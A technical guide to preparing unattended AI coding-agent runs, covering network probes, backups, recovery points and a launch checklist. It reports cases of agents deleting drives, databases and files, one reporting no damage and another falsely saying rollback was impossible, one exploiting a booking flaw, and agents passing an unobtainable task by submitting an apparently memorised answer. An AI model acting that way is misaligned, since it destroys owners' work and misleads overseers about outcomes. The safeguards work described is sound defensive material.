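| Fetch a known file from a permitted site | The expected contents arrive | An error page also counts as a reply |
| Contact an outside server that the owner runs, through the proxy and directly | Both attempts fail and the server records neither | The server may be down |
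| Contact an internal machine and the metadata address, through the proxy and directly | All attempts fail | A laptop normally has no metadata service, so there is nothing to refuse |
| Repeat the probes from a child process | The results are the same | A child process that the launcher starts may run under a different account from one the agent starts |

Any reply from the metadata service itself counts as a failure, even an authorisation error, because the request has reached the service. The probe should record only whether the service answered and discard the contents, which might include credentials. For the internal machine, the owner can choose a server that matters, such as a database, and only try to open a connection.

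Running the probes from the project's own test command is better than typing them into a second shell, because much of an agent's traffic comes from programs that other programs start, such as a server launched by a test suite. This checks that the network limit covers those programs too. Boundary-Bench's suite also tries numerical addresses and alternative ports. The owner should repeat the direct probes over IPv6, the newer form of internet address, since some Linux firewalls keep separate rules for it.

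In a two-stage run, the launcher has to test network access once in each stage. During setup, only the package registry should be reachable. After the switch to the second stage, the registry should be unreachable too, and on Linux `ip link` should list only the loopback device, which connects the environment to itself.

### Why a few refusals do not prove isolation

If a probe requests three well-known websites and the environment blocks all three, the environment might block everything that isn't on an allowlist, or it might block only a list of popular sites. Requesting a server with an obscure name, which nobody would have thought to block, is a much better test. Even then, a blocked web request doesn't show that the environment blocks other kinds of traffic.

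An agent can also reach other hosts indirectly through permitted destinations, even if its direct connections to those hosts fail. For example, a build server may contact other hosts after the agent pushes code, and a probe from inside the sandbox cannot show which ones. Anthropic warns that programs in Claude Code's sandbox may be able to reach unlisted hosts, because the built-in proxy does not inspect encrypted traffic.

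A long record of uneventful runs is no better evidence that an environment is closed, because an environment can stay open for months without any run revealing it. The first three incidents at Anthropic involved only 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, though not all of the reviewed runs had an open connection.

Probes show that the rules are working, but only for the destinations tried, so the owner can learn more by also reading the rules in force. From an administrator's account, the owner prints the active firewall rules and the proxy's current allowlist, then checks that both reject everything they don't explicitly permit. If the allowlist includes a service where the agent can write, such as a code host that accepts its pushes, the owner should count whatever the agent can change there among the things the run could destroy.

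## Whether lost work can be restored

The checks on files, identities and network reach give the owner a list of what the run could still destroy. For each item, the owner needs to know whether a good copy exists, how old that copy is, and whether the same accident could destroy it too.

When asked whether lost work can be restored, developers tend to give a general assurance, such as "it's all in Git" or "the laptop backs itself up". Even if that is true, a day's work, or several years' work, can have no usable copy.

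### From saved to restorable

Six words describe how safely work is stored. They are easy to confuse because each suggests that the work exists somewhere.

| State | What has happened | How the work can still disappear |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Saved | A program has written it to a file | Something deletes or overwrites the file |
| Committed | Git has stored it in the repository's local history | Something deletes the repository's folder, history included |
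| Pushed | Git has copied the commits to another repository, usually on a server | Someone deletes or rewrites the branch there |
| Synchronised | A program keeps a second copy identical to the first | The program copies the deletion as well |
| Backed up | A separate copy records the work as it stood at a known time | The same command deletes the copy, or the copy proves unusable |
| Restorable | Somebody has rebuilt the work from the copy and checked the contents | Something changes after the test |

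The states don't form a strict sequence. For example, a database can be backed up every night without ever being committed to Git.

Saved work is easy to lose even when nothing deletes the project. A developer quoted on Hacker News had reported Claude Code for destroying uncommitted changes, then found that one of their own tools was responsible. Each time the tool checked for updates, it reset the project folder to match the remote copy, which erased every uncommitted change to tracked files. Committing protects against a reset like this but not against the loss of the folder. The junction deletion destroyed the local Git history along with the files, and Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) also distinguishes a Git repository from an independent backup.

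Synchronisation can spread a deletion to every device, though many services keep deleted files for a while. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* describes how a venture capitalist named Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop. The agent deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photographs, and because it did so through the terminal, they never went to the Trash. Time Machine, Apple's backup program, failed to restore them. Davidov learned only after the loss, from Apple's support staff, that iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he began downloading the photographs from there. If he had noticed the loss two months later, he presumably could not have recovered them.

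Recovery software is a poor substitute for a backup. In the home-directory deletion of December 2025, according to Docker, the solid-state disk had already cleared the freed space by the time anyone tried to recover the files. Tom's Hardware reports that Guillemot, who lost 700 GB in a similar accident and had no daily backup, pieced most of it together from Git, session logs and other traces.

### What a push leaves out

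A push sends commits. Anything that isn't in a commit stays behind, and a plain `git push` normally sends only the current branch.

| What stays behind | Why | Command that reveals it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Uncommitted edits and untracked (new) files | They are in no commit | `git status --short` |
| Ignored files, such as `.env` or local data | The project has told Git to skip them | `git status --short --ignored` |
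| Stashes, which are edits set aside for later | Git keeps them in the local repository | `git stash list` |
| Commits on other local branches | A plain push doesn't include those branches | `git log HEAD --branches --not --remotes=origin --oneline` |
| Large-file objects | With Git LFS, a commit contains only a short pointer to each large file | `git lfs status` |
| Submodule commits | The main repository records only which commit of the submodule to use | `git submodule foreach --recursive 'git log HEAD --branches --not --remotes --oneline'` |
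| Databases | Their contents usually sit outside the repository | None in Git; `docker volume ls` lists storage that containers use |

Git LFS, an extension that stores large files separately, normally uploads them through a Git hook during a push. A project that replaces Git's hooks with its own can disable that upload without anyone noticing, so the commits reach the server but the large files stay on the laptop. A submodule, which is a repository nested inside another, can also contain uncommitted edits, so the owner should run the status and stash commands there too.

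Some of these files don't matter, since ignored folders are often full of downloaded packages. But the same ignore list may cover a hand-labelled dataset or the only copy of a configuration file, so somebody has to read the output and decide which files matter.

These commands mostly read records on the local machine, which may be out of date. For example, `git status` compares a branch with the local record of `origin/main`, saved at the last contact with the server. It will still report that the branch is up to date if a colleague has since deleted or rewritten the server's branch. The owner should run `git fetch --prune` before relying on the table's commands. `git ls-remote --heads origin` then lists the branches directly from the server, with the ID of the latest commit on each.

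If the server's ID for `main` matches the output of `git rev-parse main`, the local and server branches end in the same commit. Git calculates each ID from the commit's contents and its ancestors, so a match also means the branches have the same history. It doesn't cover the other rows of the table.

The owner should also run `git remote -v`, which prints the address behind the name `origin`, because that address may be a folder on the same disk. Git will push to that folder and report success, but one recursive delete could remove both repositories.

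### Recovery point

The recovery point is the moment of the latest copy that can be restored. Any work done after it is lost.

Suppose a laptop's nightly backup finishes at 02:00 on Monday. The owner works on the project for eight hours that day and starts an unattended run at 22:00. Tuesday's 02:00 backup fails because the backup disk is full, and at 05:00 the agent deletes the project.

| Copies that exist | Recovery point | Human work lost | Agent work lost |
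| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Monday's backup only | Monday, 02:00 | 8 hours | 7 hours |
| Monday's backup and a copy made at launch | Monday, 22:00 | None | 7 hours |

The backup was made 20 hours before the launch, so restoring it would lose whatever people did in that time. If five people had each worked eight hours in the same folder, 40 hours of work would be lost. Losing the agent's seven hours of work matters less because the owner can run the task again. The copy made at launch protects all the human work as long as nobody edits those files after 22:00.

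An owner deciding whether to launch should count only the copies that already exist. Tuesday's backup, had it worked, would have preserved the owner's work from that day and the agent's first four hours of work, but at 22:00 it had not yet run.

A backup made after the damage can report success without containing the lost work. Suppose the owner frees some disk space on Tuesday without noticing that the project is gone. Wednesday's backup then runs successfully at 02:00, but the project isn't in it. A status page showing "last successful backup: today" would look better than it did before the launch. If the backup program keeps only one copy, the new backup also replaces Monday's good one.

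Keeping several versions helps only if somebody notices the damage in time. With seven nightly copies, a file the agent corrupted on Monday night has no good version left after about a week of successful backups. The owner should therefore keep the launch copy separate from the scheduled backups until somebody has reviewed the run's results.

The launcher, rather than the agent, should make this copy before the agent starts, because an agent may delete files while backing them up. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a case in which the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

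Copying a repository's whole folder, including `.git`, captures nearly everything that a push omits. Backing up a Git worktree also requires copying the main repository. A running database needs its own export tool, such as `pg_dump` for PostgreSQL, because files copied while the database is writing to them may be inconsistent with each other.

### Failure domain and the Grigorev case

A recent copy is no use if it is lost along with the original. A failure domain is the set of things that one fault, command or credential can destroy. Two folders on one disk share a failure domain because the disk can fail, and so do two cloud regions if a single login can empty both. At PocketOS, one request deleted the production database's volume and its volume-level backups.

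Alexey Grigorev, who runs the data-science community DataTalks.Club, described a similar loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). He managed his course platform with Terraform, a program that creates and destroys cloud systems from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing everything it has built. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to add a second website to the same setup. Claude had advised him to keep the two separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

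The deletion followed from a series of reasonable-looking steps:

1. Grigorev was on a new computer without the state file, so Terraform treated the existing systems as absent and began creating duplicates.
2. He stopped it and asked Claude to find and delete the duplicates one by one.
3. He copied the Terraform folder from his old computer. Claude unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with the one that described the live course platform.
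4. Claude could not finish deleting the duplicates individually and switched to `terraform destroy`, which removes everything in the state file.

The command destroyed the network, the servers and the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev was at the computer when Claude explained that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. That sounded logical to him, so he let the command run. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to the small setup mistake on the new laptop.

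AWS made an automatic snapshot of the database every night at 02:00. When Grigorev discovered the loss at about 23:00, he looked for the latest snapshot, which should have been about 21 hours old. The console listed no snapshots, although the event log confirmed that AWS had made one. AWS support later told him that the deletion request had also covered the snapshots.

The support staff then found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own console. He had upgraded his support plan to get a faster reply, which added about 10% to his bill. The database was back 24 hours after the deletion, with 1,943,200 rows in its table of course answers. Nobody could have relied on this recovery at launch. Before the accident, Grigorev would have said the database was backed up every night, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*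 notes that he had counted on those snapshots as backups. They were recent enough, but they were in the same failure domain as the database, and he hadn't fully tested restoring from them.

Grigorev has since added backups that Terraform does not manage. They are stored separately from the database, in Amazon's file storage, which now keeps old versions of deleted files. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, though he points out that a command can switch it off. This protection helps against a mistaken `destroy`, but an agent with an administrator's credential could remove it while trying to clear an error message.

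The new copies appear to be in the same AWS account as the database. If so, destroying the database through Terraform would no longer destroy them, but someone with administrator access to the account still could. A copy in a second account that the agent cannot log in to would survive the misuse of any credential in the first. Grigorev is considering separate accounts for development and production in his new project.

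### The C: drive and the nightly network copy

A backup in a separate failure domain limited the damage when Claude Code deleted the contents of a user's C: drive on the night of 6 October 2026. According to Lautier, in *Claude Code vide le disque C d'un utilisateur, son NAS le sauve*, an American mortgage seller named Zac had left the agent running unattended, as he often did for hours at a time, with permission checks switched off. The deletion came from a PowerShell command that the agent had put together incorrectly.

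Zac recovered about 98% of his files from a Synology NAS, a storage device on his own network that took a full copy of the machine every evening. Life.ru's *«Это же безумие»* gives the same figure, which comes from Zac himself. It is a poor measure of how much work he lost, because a Windows system drive contains many thousands of program files that anyone can reinstall, while the missing 2% could include the documents he had edited that day, after the last copy.

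Lautier writes that the NAS pulls the backup from the computer. The computer doesn't need permission to change old copies, which makes this safer than having it write backups to a shared network folder. If the computer had been able to write to the backup folder as a network drive, a wider version of the same mistake could have emptied that folder too.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to Zac that auto mode would almost certainly have blocked the command. He may well be right, since Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* lists mass file deletion among the actions the classifier checks for, and a command aimed at a whole drive is an obvious example. But auto mode missed some equally clear cases in Anthropic's own experiment. A badly formed command is also hard for any reviewer to judge from its text, because the shell may do something different from what the text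 suggests. The nightly copy worked without anyone having to recognise the danger.

Zac has since written rules that forbid deletion commands on his important folders. They are worth having, despite the usual weakness of deny rules.

### Folder names without contents

Another Windows user had no complete copy of the files that Claude Code deleted. CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026) summarises a report that the user posted on GitHub in October 2026. The user had asked Claude Code to analyse a machine-learning competition, for which it started several helper agents. One of them decided to clear up temporary files, made a mistake in the command, and began deleting personal files and projects.

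The deletion went on for about 50 minutes. The user tried to stop it and got a message that the task had stopped, but the deletion continued. Claude Code then checked that the main folders, such as Documents and Downloads, still existed. They did, so it reported no damage, even though the folders were empty. The user lost most of the 116 GB permanently and recovered only the projects that were already on GitHub.

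This is one user's account, but the faulty check is common. People make the same mistake with backups when they check only that the expected folders are on the disk. A total size or file count is better evidence. A checksum, a short value calculated from a file's contents, is better still because it will almost certainly differ if any part of the file changes.

On Linux, the owner can record a checksum for every file in a project just before making the launch copy:

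`find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} + > /safe/place/manifest.txt`

Running `sha256sum --quiet -c /safe/place/manifest.txt` inside a restored copy lists each file that is missing or different. The manifest should be stored where the agent can't write. It should cover only files that nobody will change before the copy is complete, or the comparison will report differences that don't matter.

### A restore route that doesn't depend on the agent

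An agent can also wrongly report that lost work can't be restored. After the Replit agent deleted Lemkin's production database in July 2025, it told him that the platform's rollback function would not work in this case. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* records that the false claim delayed the recovery.

Lemkin told Fortune afterwards that he should have challenged the agent's answer rather than relied on it. Challenging it would have been easier if he had rolled back a test database the week before, because he would have known which button to press and roughly how long it took. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had since improved its rollback systems and begun automatically separating development databases from production ones.

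Before launch, the owner should write down where each copy is, which account can read it, and how to restore it. The owner should keep this note, and any passwords needed for the restore, where the run cannot reach them. The user who lost a home directory in December 2025 also lost the keychain in it. If that keychain had held the only password to an encrypted backup, the user could not have restored the backup even if it was intact.

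### Testing the copies before launch

The owner can find out whether the remote repository is complete by cloning it afresh into an empty folder, preferably on another computer:

`git clone --recurse-submodules <address> fresh-copy`

The test clone should use the server's address, because cloning from the existing folder would test only that folder. Cloning onto another computer also shows whether the owner can log in without the machine that might be lost. If the project uses Git LFS, the clone should download the large files too, and an error during that download may mean that somebody never uploaded one.

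Comparing the clone with the working folder shows most of what the clone is missing. With both folders on one machine and the same branch checked out, `diff -rq --exclude=.git project fresh-copy` lists every file that differs or exists in only one of them, including uncommitted edits and ignored files. It doesn't list stashes or other branches, so the earlier commands are still necessary. The best final test is to build the project from the clone, because people often notice a missing configuration file only then.

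For backups of other data, the owner should restore a sample to a new location, never over the originals, and compare its checksums with the manifest to check the contents. A useful sample includes a file edited shortly before the copy, a very large file, and a file from deep inside the folder tree. Restoring a sample can't prove that every file is intact, but it reveals failures that affect the whole backup, such as a wrong password, an empty backup or a schedule that stopped months ago.

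Databases need a slightly different test, which Grigorev now runs automatically. At about 03:00 each night, an hour after the regular backup, a small program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program then counts the rows in one table. If the count works, the system stops the restored database and keeps it until the next night, so Grigorev also has a recent replacement ready to start.

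Restoring the database and counting a table's rows is a much better check than confirming that a backup file exists, because it uses the real restore route every day. A successful count shows that the database opens and the table is readable, but an old backup would pass too. Comparing the row count and the newest row's date with the live database would catch that. An owner who runs agents every night could do a full restore weekly and a quick sample before each launch. But the launch copy should have its checksums compared every time, because it is new each time.

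Finally, the owner checks that the agent cannot destroy the backups. For cloud backups, the owner uses the permission queries described earlier to check whether the agent can delete backups or old versions, shorten how long the service keeps them, or switch off deletion protection. For a backup disk or network drive, the owner puts a worthless marker file next to the real backups and tries to change and delete it from the agent's account. Both attempts should fail.

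A hosted repository needs protection against force pushes, which replace a branch's history on the server. Many code hosts let an owner set a branch to refuse them. To test this, the owner can create a scratch branch with the same protection, then try to rewrite and delete it using the agent's identity. Both attempts should fail, and if either succeeds, only the scratch branch is affected. An ordinary push to an unprotected scratch branch should succeed, which shows that the credential works. A push with Git's `--dry-run` option doesn't test the protection, because it never sends the change that the server should refuse.

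Branch protection covers only branches. If the agent's identity can delete the whole repository or edit the protection rules, the scratch-branch test will still pass, but the repository will be at risk. These powers usually come with administrator rights, so the owner should confirm in the service's settings that the agent doesn't have them. Keeping a second clone that the agent's identity can't reach takes little effort and provides a backup either way.

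### Effects that no backup reverses

Restoring data changes only what the owner's own systems contain. It can't recall an email that customers have read or a file that has leaked to a stranger. The owner can cancel a leaked password but can't make a leaked list of patients private again. Restoring the database that recorded a payment won't return the money, though the owner may get it back if the recipient or the bank agrees.

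Restoring a database can worsen effects outside it, such as payments and sent emails. Suppose a run charges 200 customers at 03:00 and corrupts the billing database at 04:00, and the owner restores the database to its state at 22:00 the night before. The database no longer contains the charges, so the next billing job may charge the same customers again. Before restarting anything that sends messages or moves money, the owner has to compare the restored records with those of the bank or the email service.

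Small actions can be just as irreversible. Life.ru reported that a user asked a Claude-based agent to book a session at an Australian gym. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and cancelled a stranger's reservation to move its user up the queue. It could not then restore the reservation. A complete backup of the user's computer would not have helped, because the booking was on the gym's system.

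The owner has to prevent actions that can't be undone, either by withholding the identity that can perform them or by blocking the service that carries them out. A run that prepares customer emails can save them as drafts for a person to send in the morning. A run that works on billing code can use the payment provider's test mode, where no real money moves. The launcher should then check that the key is a test key, since a live key would accept the same requests.

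## Whether the task can still be done within the limits

Before launch, the owner needs to know whether the agent can finish the task within the limits. Withholding an identity or blocking a service makes sense only if the job can be done without it. A common objection to strict limits is that long runs fail under them. An agent that can't install a package at 22:00 may spend the night trying, and an owner who discovers this in the morning may well switch the limits off next time.

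A task is feasible under a set of limits if at least one way of completing it uses only permitted actions. Completing the task once within the limits proves that it is feasible, but a failed attempt proves much less, because another method might have worked. Even if a task is feasible, the agent may fail at it or complete it only at great expense.

### What the restrictions cost in Boundary-Bench

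Davidovich and colleagues built Boundary-Bench to measure this cost. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark in which agents work at a command line on jobs such as compiling a program or repairing a Git repository. Twelve models, each paired with a harness, attempted every task three times under each of three policies:

- *Open*: the agent has administrator rights, an unrestricted network connection and a writable disk.
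- *Ordinary user*: the agent loses its administrator rights but keeps the open network and disk.
- *Strictest*: the agent also gets the domain allowlist, a mostly read-only disk and tighter controls on its privileges.

That makes 9,612 runs. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they learned of them only from ordinary error messages.

For all 12 pairs, the success rate was 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points lower under the strictest policy than under the open one, and the mean cost per task was 16.0% to 167.3% higher. The table shows four of the pairs, with the cost of one pass through all 89 tasks.

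| Model and harness | Success, open to strictest | Cost, open to strictest |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% to 74.9% | $46.20 to $123.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.9% to 74.2% | $45.59 to $58.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% to 53.9% | $13.28 to $15.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% to 55.1% | $113.89 to $138.21 |

Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but by far the largest rise in cost. A model's score in an open environment is therefore a poor guide to its performance under restrictions.

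Most of the drop in success came from removing administrator rights. Averaged over the 12 pairs, success was about 74% under the open policy, 61% as an ordinary user and 59% under the strictest policy. The last drop is small partly because an ordinary user already can't write to most system folders, so making them read-only changes little.

### Which tasks were possible at all

Some of these failures were unavoidable because the policy forbade something the task required. To find those tasks, the researchers checked each one in up to three steps:

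1. They ran the benchmark's own reference solution under the strictest policy. It still worked for 50 tasks.
2. For the other 39, they tried to write a solution that used only permitted actions. They succeeded for 32.
3. They examined the remaining seven and found that each task's own instructions conflicted with the policy.

One of the seven tasks, `count-dataset-tokens`, asks the agent to count the tokens (the units of text a language model processes) in a dataset on Hugging Face. The allowlist excludes Hugging Face, and no permitted site has a copy of the file the agent needs. The agent can't reconstruct the file from other data either, so it can't complete the task legitimately unless the task or the policy changes.

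Even so, 13 runs of this task passed. The agents submitted the correct number, 79,586, and the benchmark's test checked only whether that number appeared in the answer file. In the run the researchers describe in detail, the agent had never obtained the data. They suspect the model had memorised the answer but can't confirm it. An owner who runs an infeasible job overnight could likewise find a plausible result that the agent didn't produce by doing the job.

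The other six tasks require the agent to install or configure something in a protected location. For example, `build-pov-ray` requires a program in `/usr/local/bin`, which is read-only under the policy.

The researchers also had to correct the official tests for five of the 32 adapted tasks. One task is to build the database program SQLite and make it available as a command. Agents often did this in their own workspace, but the test checked only the location where an administrator would install it. Under the strictest policy, the success rate on that task was 0% with the original test and 80.6% with the corrected one. An owner should therefore check that the job's acceptance tests cover the places where the agent is allowed to write.

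### How runs failed on the feasible tasks

On the 82 tasks with a known permitted solution, and with the corrected tests, success still fell by 7.4 points.

| Outcome | Open | Ordinary user | Strictest |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

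The agents rarely gave up. Under the strictest policy, runs with at least one network refusal averaged 10.5 refusals, and one run had 171. Some were probably automatic retries by package installers. An owner can't count on an agent to stop and report that something is missing, so the launcher needs its own limits on time and spending.

When the reference solution stopped working under the limits, agents were also more likely to fail, so it was a good predictor. On the 32 tasks where it broke, agents' success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 where it still worked, the rate fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which is within the range of chance. The two groups were about equally hard in the open environment, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Replaying the reference solution needs no model and takes place before any agent starts, so it is an easy way to get an early warning.

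All of this evidence comes from one benchmark, with three attempts per task and a single reasoning-effort setting. The researchers work for Accomplish AI, which paid for the experiment. They didn't measure how much security the restrictions add, so the results show the drawbacks of the restrictions but not whether the added security justifies them.

### Rehearsing the job

Most projects have an installation command, a build and a set of tests. Running these under the real limits shows whether the agent can build and test its attempts, though not whether it will solve the problem. This is the nearest equivalent to running a reference solution, which few owners have for work that nobody has done yet.

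The rehearsal should use the environment that the launch script creates, under the agent's account. The owner first runs the build and tests without the limits to find any failures that the limits didn't cause. Then the owner repeats them with the limits on and opens a fresh session to check the result. On one Boundary-Bench task, every agent pair installed a statistics package that worked only in the agent's own session, so the tests that opened a new session failed every time.

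A rehearsal also reveals limits that are stricter than the owner intended. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which can confine the whole Claude Code process, starts even if its default settings file is missing. It then blocks the network and nearly all writes, so an otherwise feasible job fails.

Logs of refused requests show what access the job lacks. When the Copilot agent's firewall blocks a request, the warning gives the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, according to GitHub's *Customize the firewall*. The firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that run before the agent starts, so the owner has to check those separately.

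It is easy to misjudge what a job will need. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), an experiment on a class of logic problems, the researchers wanted to keep their agents off the internet but left the connection open so that the agents could install packages. No agent tried to install anything, and the researchers concluded that full network isolation would have been more robust. A short rehearsal might have shown beforehand that the agents did not need the connection.

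Guessed limits can also be too strict. *ActPlane* (2026) tested policies that a program wrote from task descriptions alone. The policies stopped 78 of 106 unsafe behaviours, but also triggered on 16% of the tasks the agent had already been doing safely.

### Installing dependencies first

Missing packages are the most predictable obstacle. The two-stage arrangement described earlier, which allows network access only during installation, supplies most of them. Codex's cloud environments work this way by default, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* calls environment setup "the most important step" for making its cloud agents effective.

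In a forum thread, *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, the agent couldn't finish installing a JavaScript project's packages and decided to try the tests anyway. Another user suggested moving the installation into the setup script. This may take more than one attempt, since a user who replied was still getting errors from a different package.

The owner should also pin the package versions, so that the run uses the same environment as the rehearsal. Some installation steps are unnecessary. Several of Boundary-Bench's reference solutions broke while installing tools the task didn't need, and the researchers removed those steps.

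### Budgeting for restricted runs

Restrictions slow an agent down when it has to find another way to do something. Davidovich and colleagues compared successful runs by the same agent on the same task, with and without the strictest policy. On tasks where the reference solution had broken, the restricted runs took 36% more time and 70% more tokens. On the other tasks, they found no measurable difference. When failed runs were included, the mean cost on the first group of tasks was 2.59 times what it was without the policy.

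Suppose a job takes six hours and costs $20 in an open environment. If the rehearsal passes unchanged, the usual margin should be enough. If it passes only after workarounds, these averages suggest the job would take a little over eight hours and cost about $52. The time estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the runs that hit their time limit. A timed trial on a small part of the real work is a better guide, because Terminal-Bench tasks are not overnight jobs.

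A task that still succeeds under tighter limits may need a larger budget. The researchers ran two tasks 100 times under the open policy and 100 times under the strictest one, using GPT-5.6 Luna. When the task was building a C compiler, success stayed at about 84%, but the median cost rose 2.9-fold. When it was training an image classifier, success fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. The agent was nearly always rebuilding tools from source or looking for substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, so it is much cheaper to find out that a job is infeasible in rehearsal than overnight.

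An owner may be able to avoid some of this extra work by telling the agent where it may install things, which sites are blocked and which packages are already installed. The agents in Boundary-Bench had to find this out by trial and error, and the study doesn't show how much work telling them would save. An owner who allows more time for the run also needs to check that the agent's credentials will last until it ends.

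### Granting a narrow exception

If the rehearsal fails because the job needs something the limits block, the owner should first try to supply it without widening them. For `count-dataset-tokens`, the owner would download the dataset file before launch. Packages could come from an internal mirror. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes whose package requests go to internal mirrors or selected snapshots, although some traffic still reaches outside services.

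An exception should cover only the request that failed. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes how users can add individual hosts instead of disabling the firewall. The settings described in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* can restrict domains and HTTP methods, so an owner could allow downloads from a site without allowing ordinary uploads. After adding the exception, the owner reruns the probes to check that everything else is still blocked.

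Administrator rights may be worth granting if the owner can enforce the limits from outside. An agent with administrator rights in a disposable virtual machine can install software anywhere in that machine without gaining access to the owner's files, as long as the host controls the network and the mounts. This setup should make the six tasks with protected locations feasible and might recover much of the loss in Boundary-Bench, though the researchers didn't test it.

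Exceptions tend to accumulate, because nobody notices when a job no longer needs one. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the unneeded ones. Its program detects malicious instructions in the rule files that coding agents read. It lists the permissions that a file requests, then runs the same task from the same starting point with and without one of them. If both results pass the same tests, the task didn't need that permission. In the paper's running example, a file tells an agent to upload an archive before renaming a function. The renaming also succeeds without network access, so the program flags the upload.

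The method flagged all 314 malicious files in the evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file. An owner can apply the same idea to an allowlist by removing an entry and repeating the rehearsal. Removing an entry changes nothing if a wildcard still covers the same site. Two entries may also each look unnecessary because either can replace the other, so the owner should remove entries one after another and repeat the rehearsal after each removal.

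### Would a broader environment be a better bargain?

All this preparation supports Anthropic's point that sandboxes need a lot of upkeep. The alternative is to rely on auto mode in a broader environment. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that one of Nuro's overnight agents produced three pull requests between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m.

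These gains show that auto mode is convenient, but they don't show that it beats a well-prepared sandbox. Anthropic doesn't compare the two, and the users who adopted auto mode may have been more productive anyway. Review can also stop legitimate work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it blocked 19.8% of safe actions and let through 81.0% of unsafe ones.

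A higher completion rate can also hide harm. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents given incomplete instructions mostly guessed what the user wanted instead of failing, and that 55.8 to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. If agents complete more tasks when given broader access, they may have completed some of them when they should have stopped.

*Sandlock* (2026) raises a more fundamental objection to fixed limits: the owner has to choose them before the agent decides what to run, but the safe choice may depend on what happens later. It suggests, among other things, splitting the work into stages with different limits. For an overnight run, the owner can set the run to stop before a stage that needs wider access, then start that stage in the morning.

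The rehearsal shows how much a broader environment would help. If the build and tests pass unchanged, there is little reason to loosen the limits, since Boundary-Bench suggests that strict limits hinder the agent very little. If they fail because the agent can't access a package or folder, preparation or a narrow exception is usually enough. The choice is hard only when the job itself needs to change live systems, and a job like that shouldn't run unattended. Even the auto mode users Vorwerck interviewed are cautious with live systems. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto, for example, switches auto mode off for production infrastructure and checks each action by hand.

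## A launch checklist worked through from start to finish

An owner can combine the checks on files, identities, network reach, copies and feasibility into one checklist and work through it in the same order before every unattended run. Each item needs a claim about the run, an observation that supports the claim, a result that stops the launch, and a person responsible for it. Without the observation, nobody can tell when an item has failed.

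| Step | Claim | Observation that supports it | Result that stops the launch | Person responsible |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Copy | Every commit exists on the server | Server and local branch IDs match, and no stash or submodule commit remains behind | Work that exists only on this machine | Run owner |
| Copy | Valuable files outside Git have a second copy | Somebody has read the list of ignored and untracked files, and a restored sample matches its checksums | A valuable file without a copy, or a mismatch | Whoever made the data |
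| Build | The environment matches its description | Image ID, harness version, mounts and settings agree with the written record | Any unexplained difference | Platform engineer |
| Probe | The agent can change only expendable files | Markers outside the workspace survive, and a write inside it succeeds | A changed marker, or a refused ordinary write | Platform engineer |
| Probe | The agent cannot destroy the backups | A marker beside the backups survives, and a permission query shows no right to delete them | A changed marker, or a right to delete | Backup administrator |
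| Probe | The agent has only the identities on the owner's list | A secret scan finds no others, and each service reports the expected account | An unlisted credential or account | Run owner |
| Probe | No identity can cause a disaster the owner has named | Permission queries answer "no" for each disaster | A "yes", or no clear answer | Administrator of each service |
| Probe | Credentials last as long as the run | Each expiry time falls after the run's time limit, with a margin | An earlier or unknown expiry time | Run owner |
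| Probe | The run can reach only listed destinations | A permitted site answers, while a test server and several internal machines record no connection | Any other connection, or a permitted site that fails | Network administrator |
| Probe | Tools outside the shell meet the same limits | The file and network probes give the same results through each tool | A tool that reaches further, or that nobody tested | Platform engineer |
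| Rehearse | The agent can do the job within the limits | Installation, build and tests pass under them | A failure that the limits cause | Run owner |
| Launch | Nothing has changed since the probes | The environment ID is the same, and the short probes pass again | Any difference | Run owner |
| Launch | The launcher can end the run | A dummy job with a one-minute limit stops, and none of its processes remain | A surviving process | Platform engineer |

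The last item guards against a fault that one Claude Code user encountered in October 2026, when a task kept deleting files despite a message that it had stopped.

In a small team, one person may fill several of these roles. The last column matters most where the run owner can't judge the answer alone. For example, only the person who labelled a dataset knows whether anyone could label it again, and often only an administrator can see everything an access role permits.

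### Why the steps come in this order

The checklist starts with making copies because every later step runs something that could damage files. A probe that touches only a marker is harmless, but a mistake in its path could make it touch something else. Guillemot lost his 700 GB home directory to a test of a deletion safeguard.

Probing comes before the rehearsal because installing a package can run its publisher's code, which could use any folder or token left in the environment by mistake.

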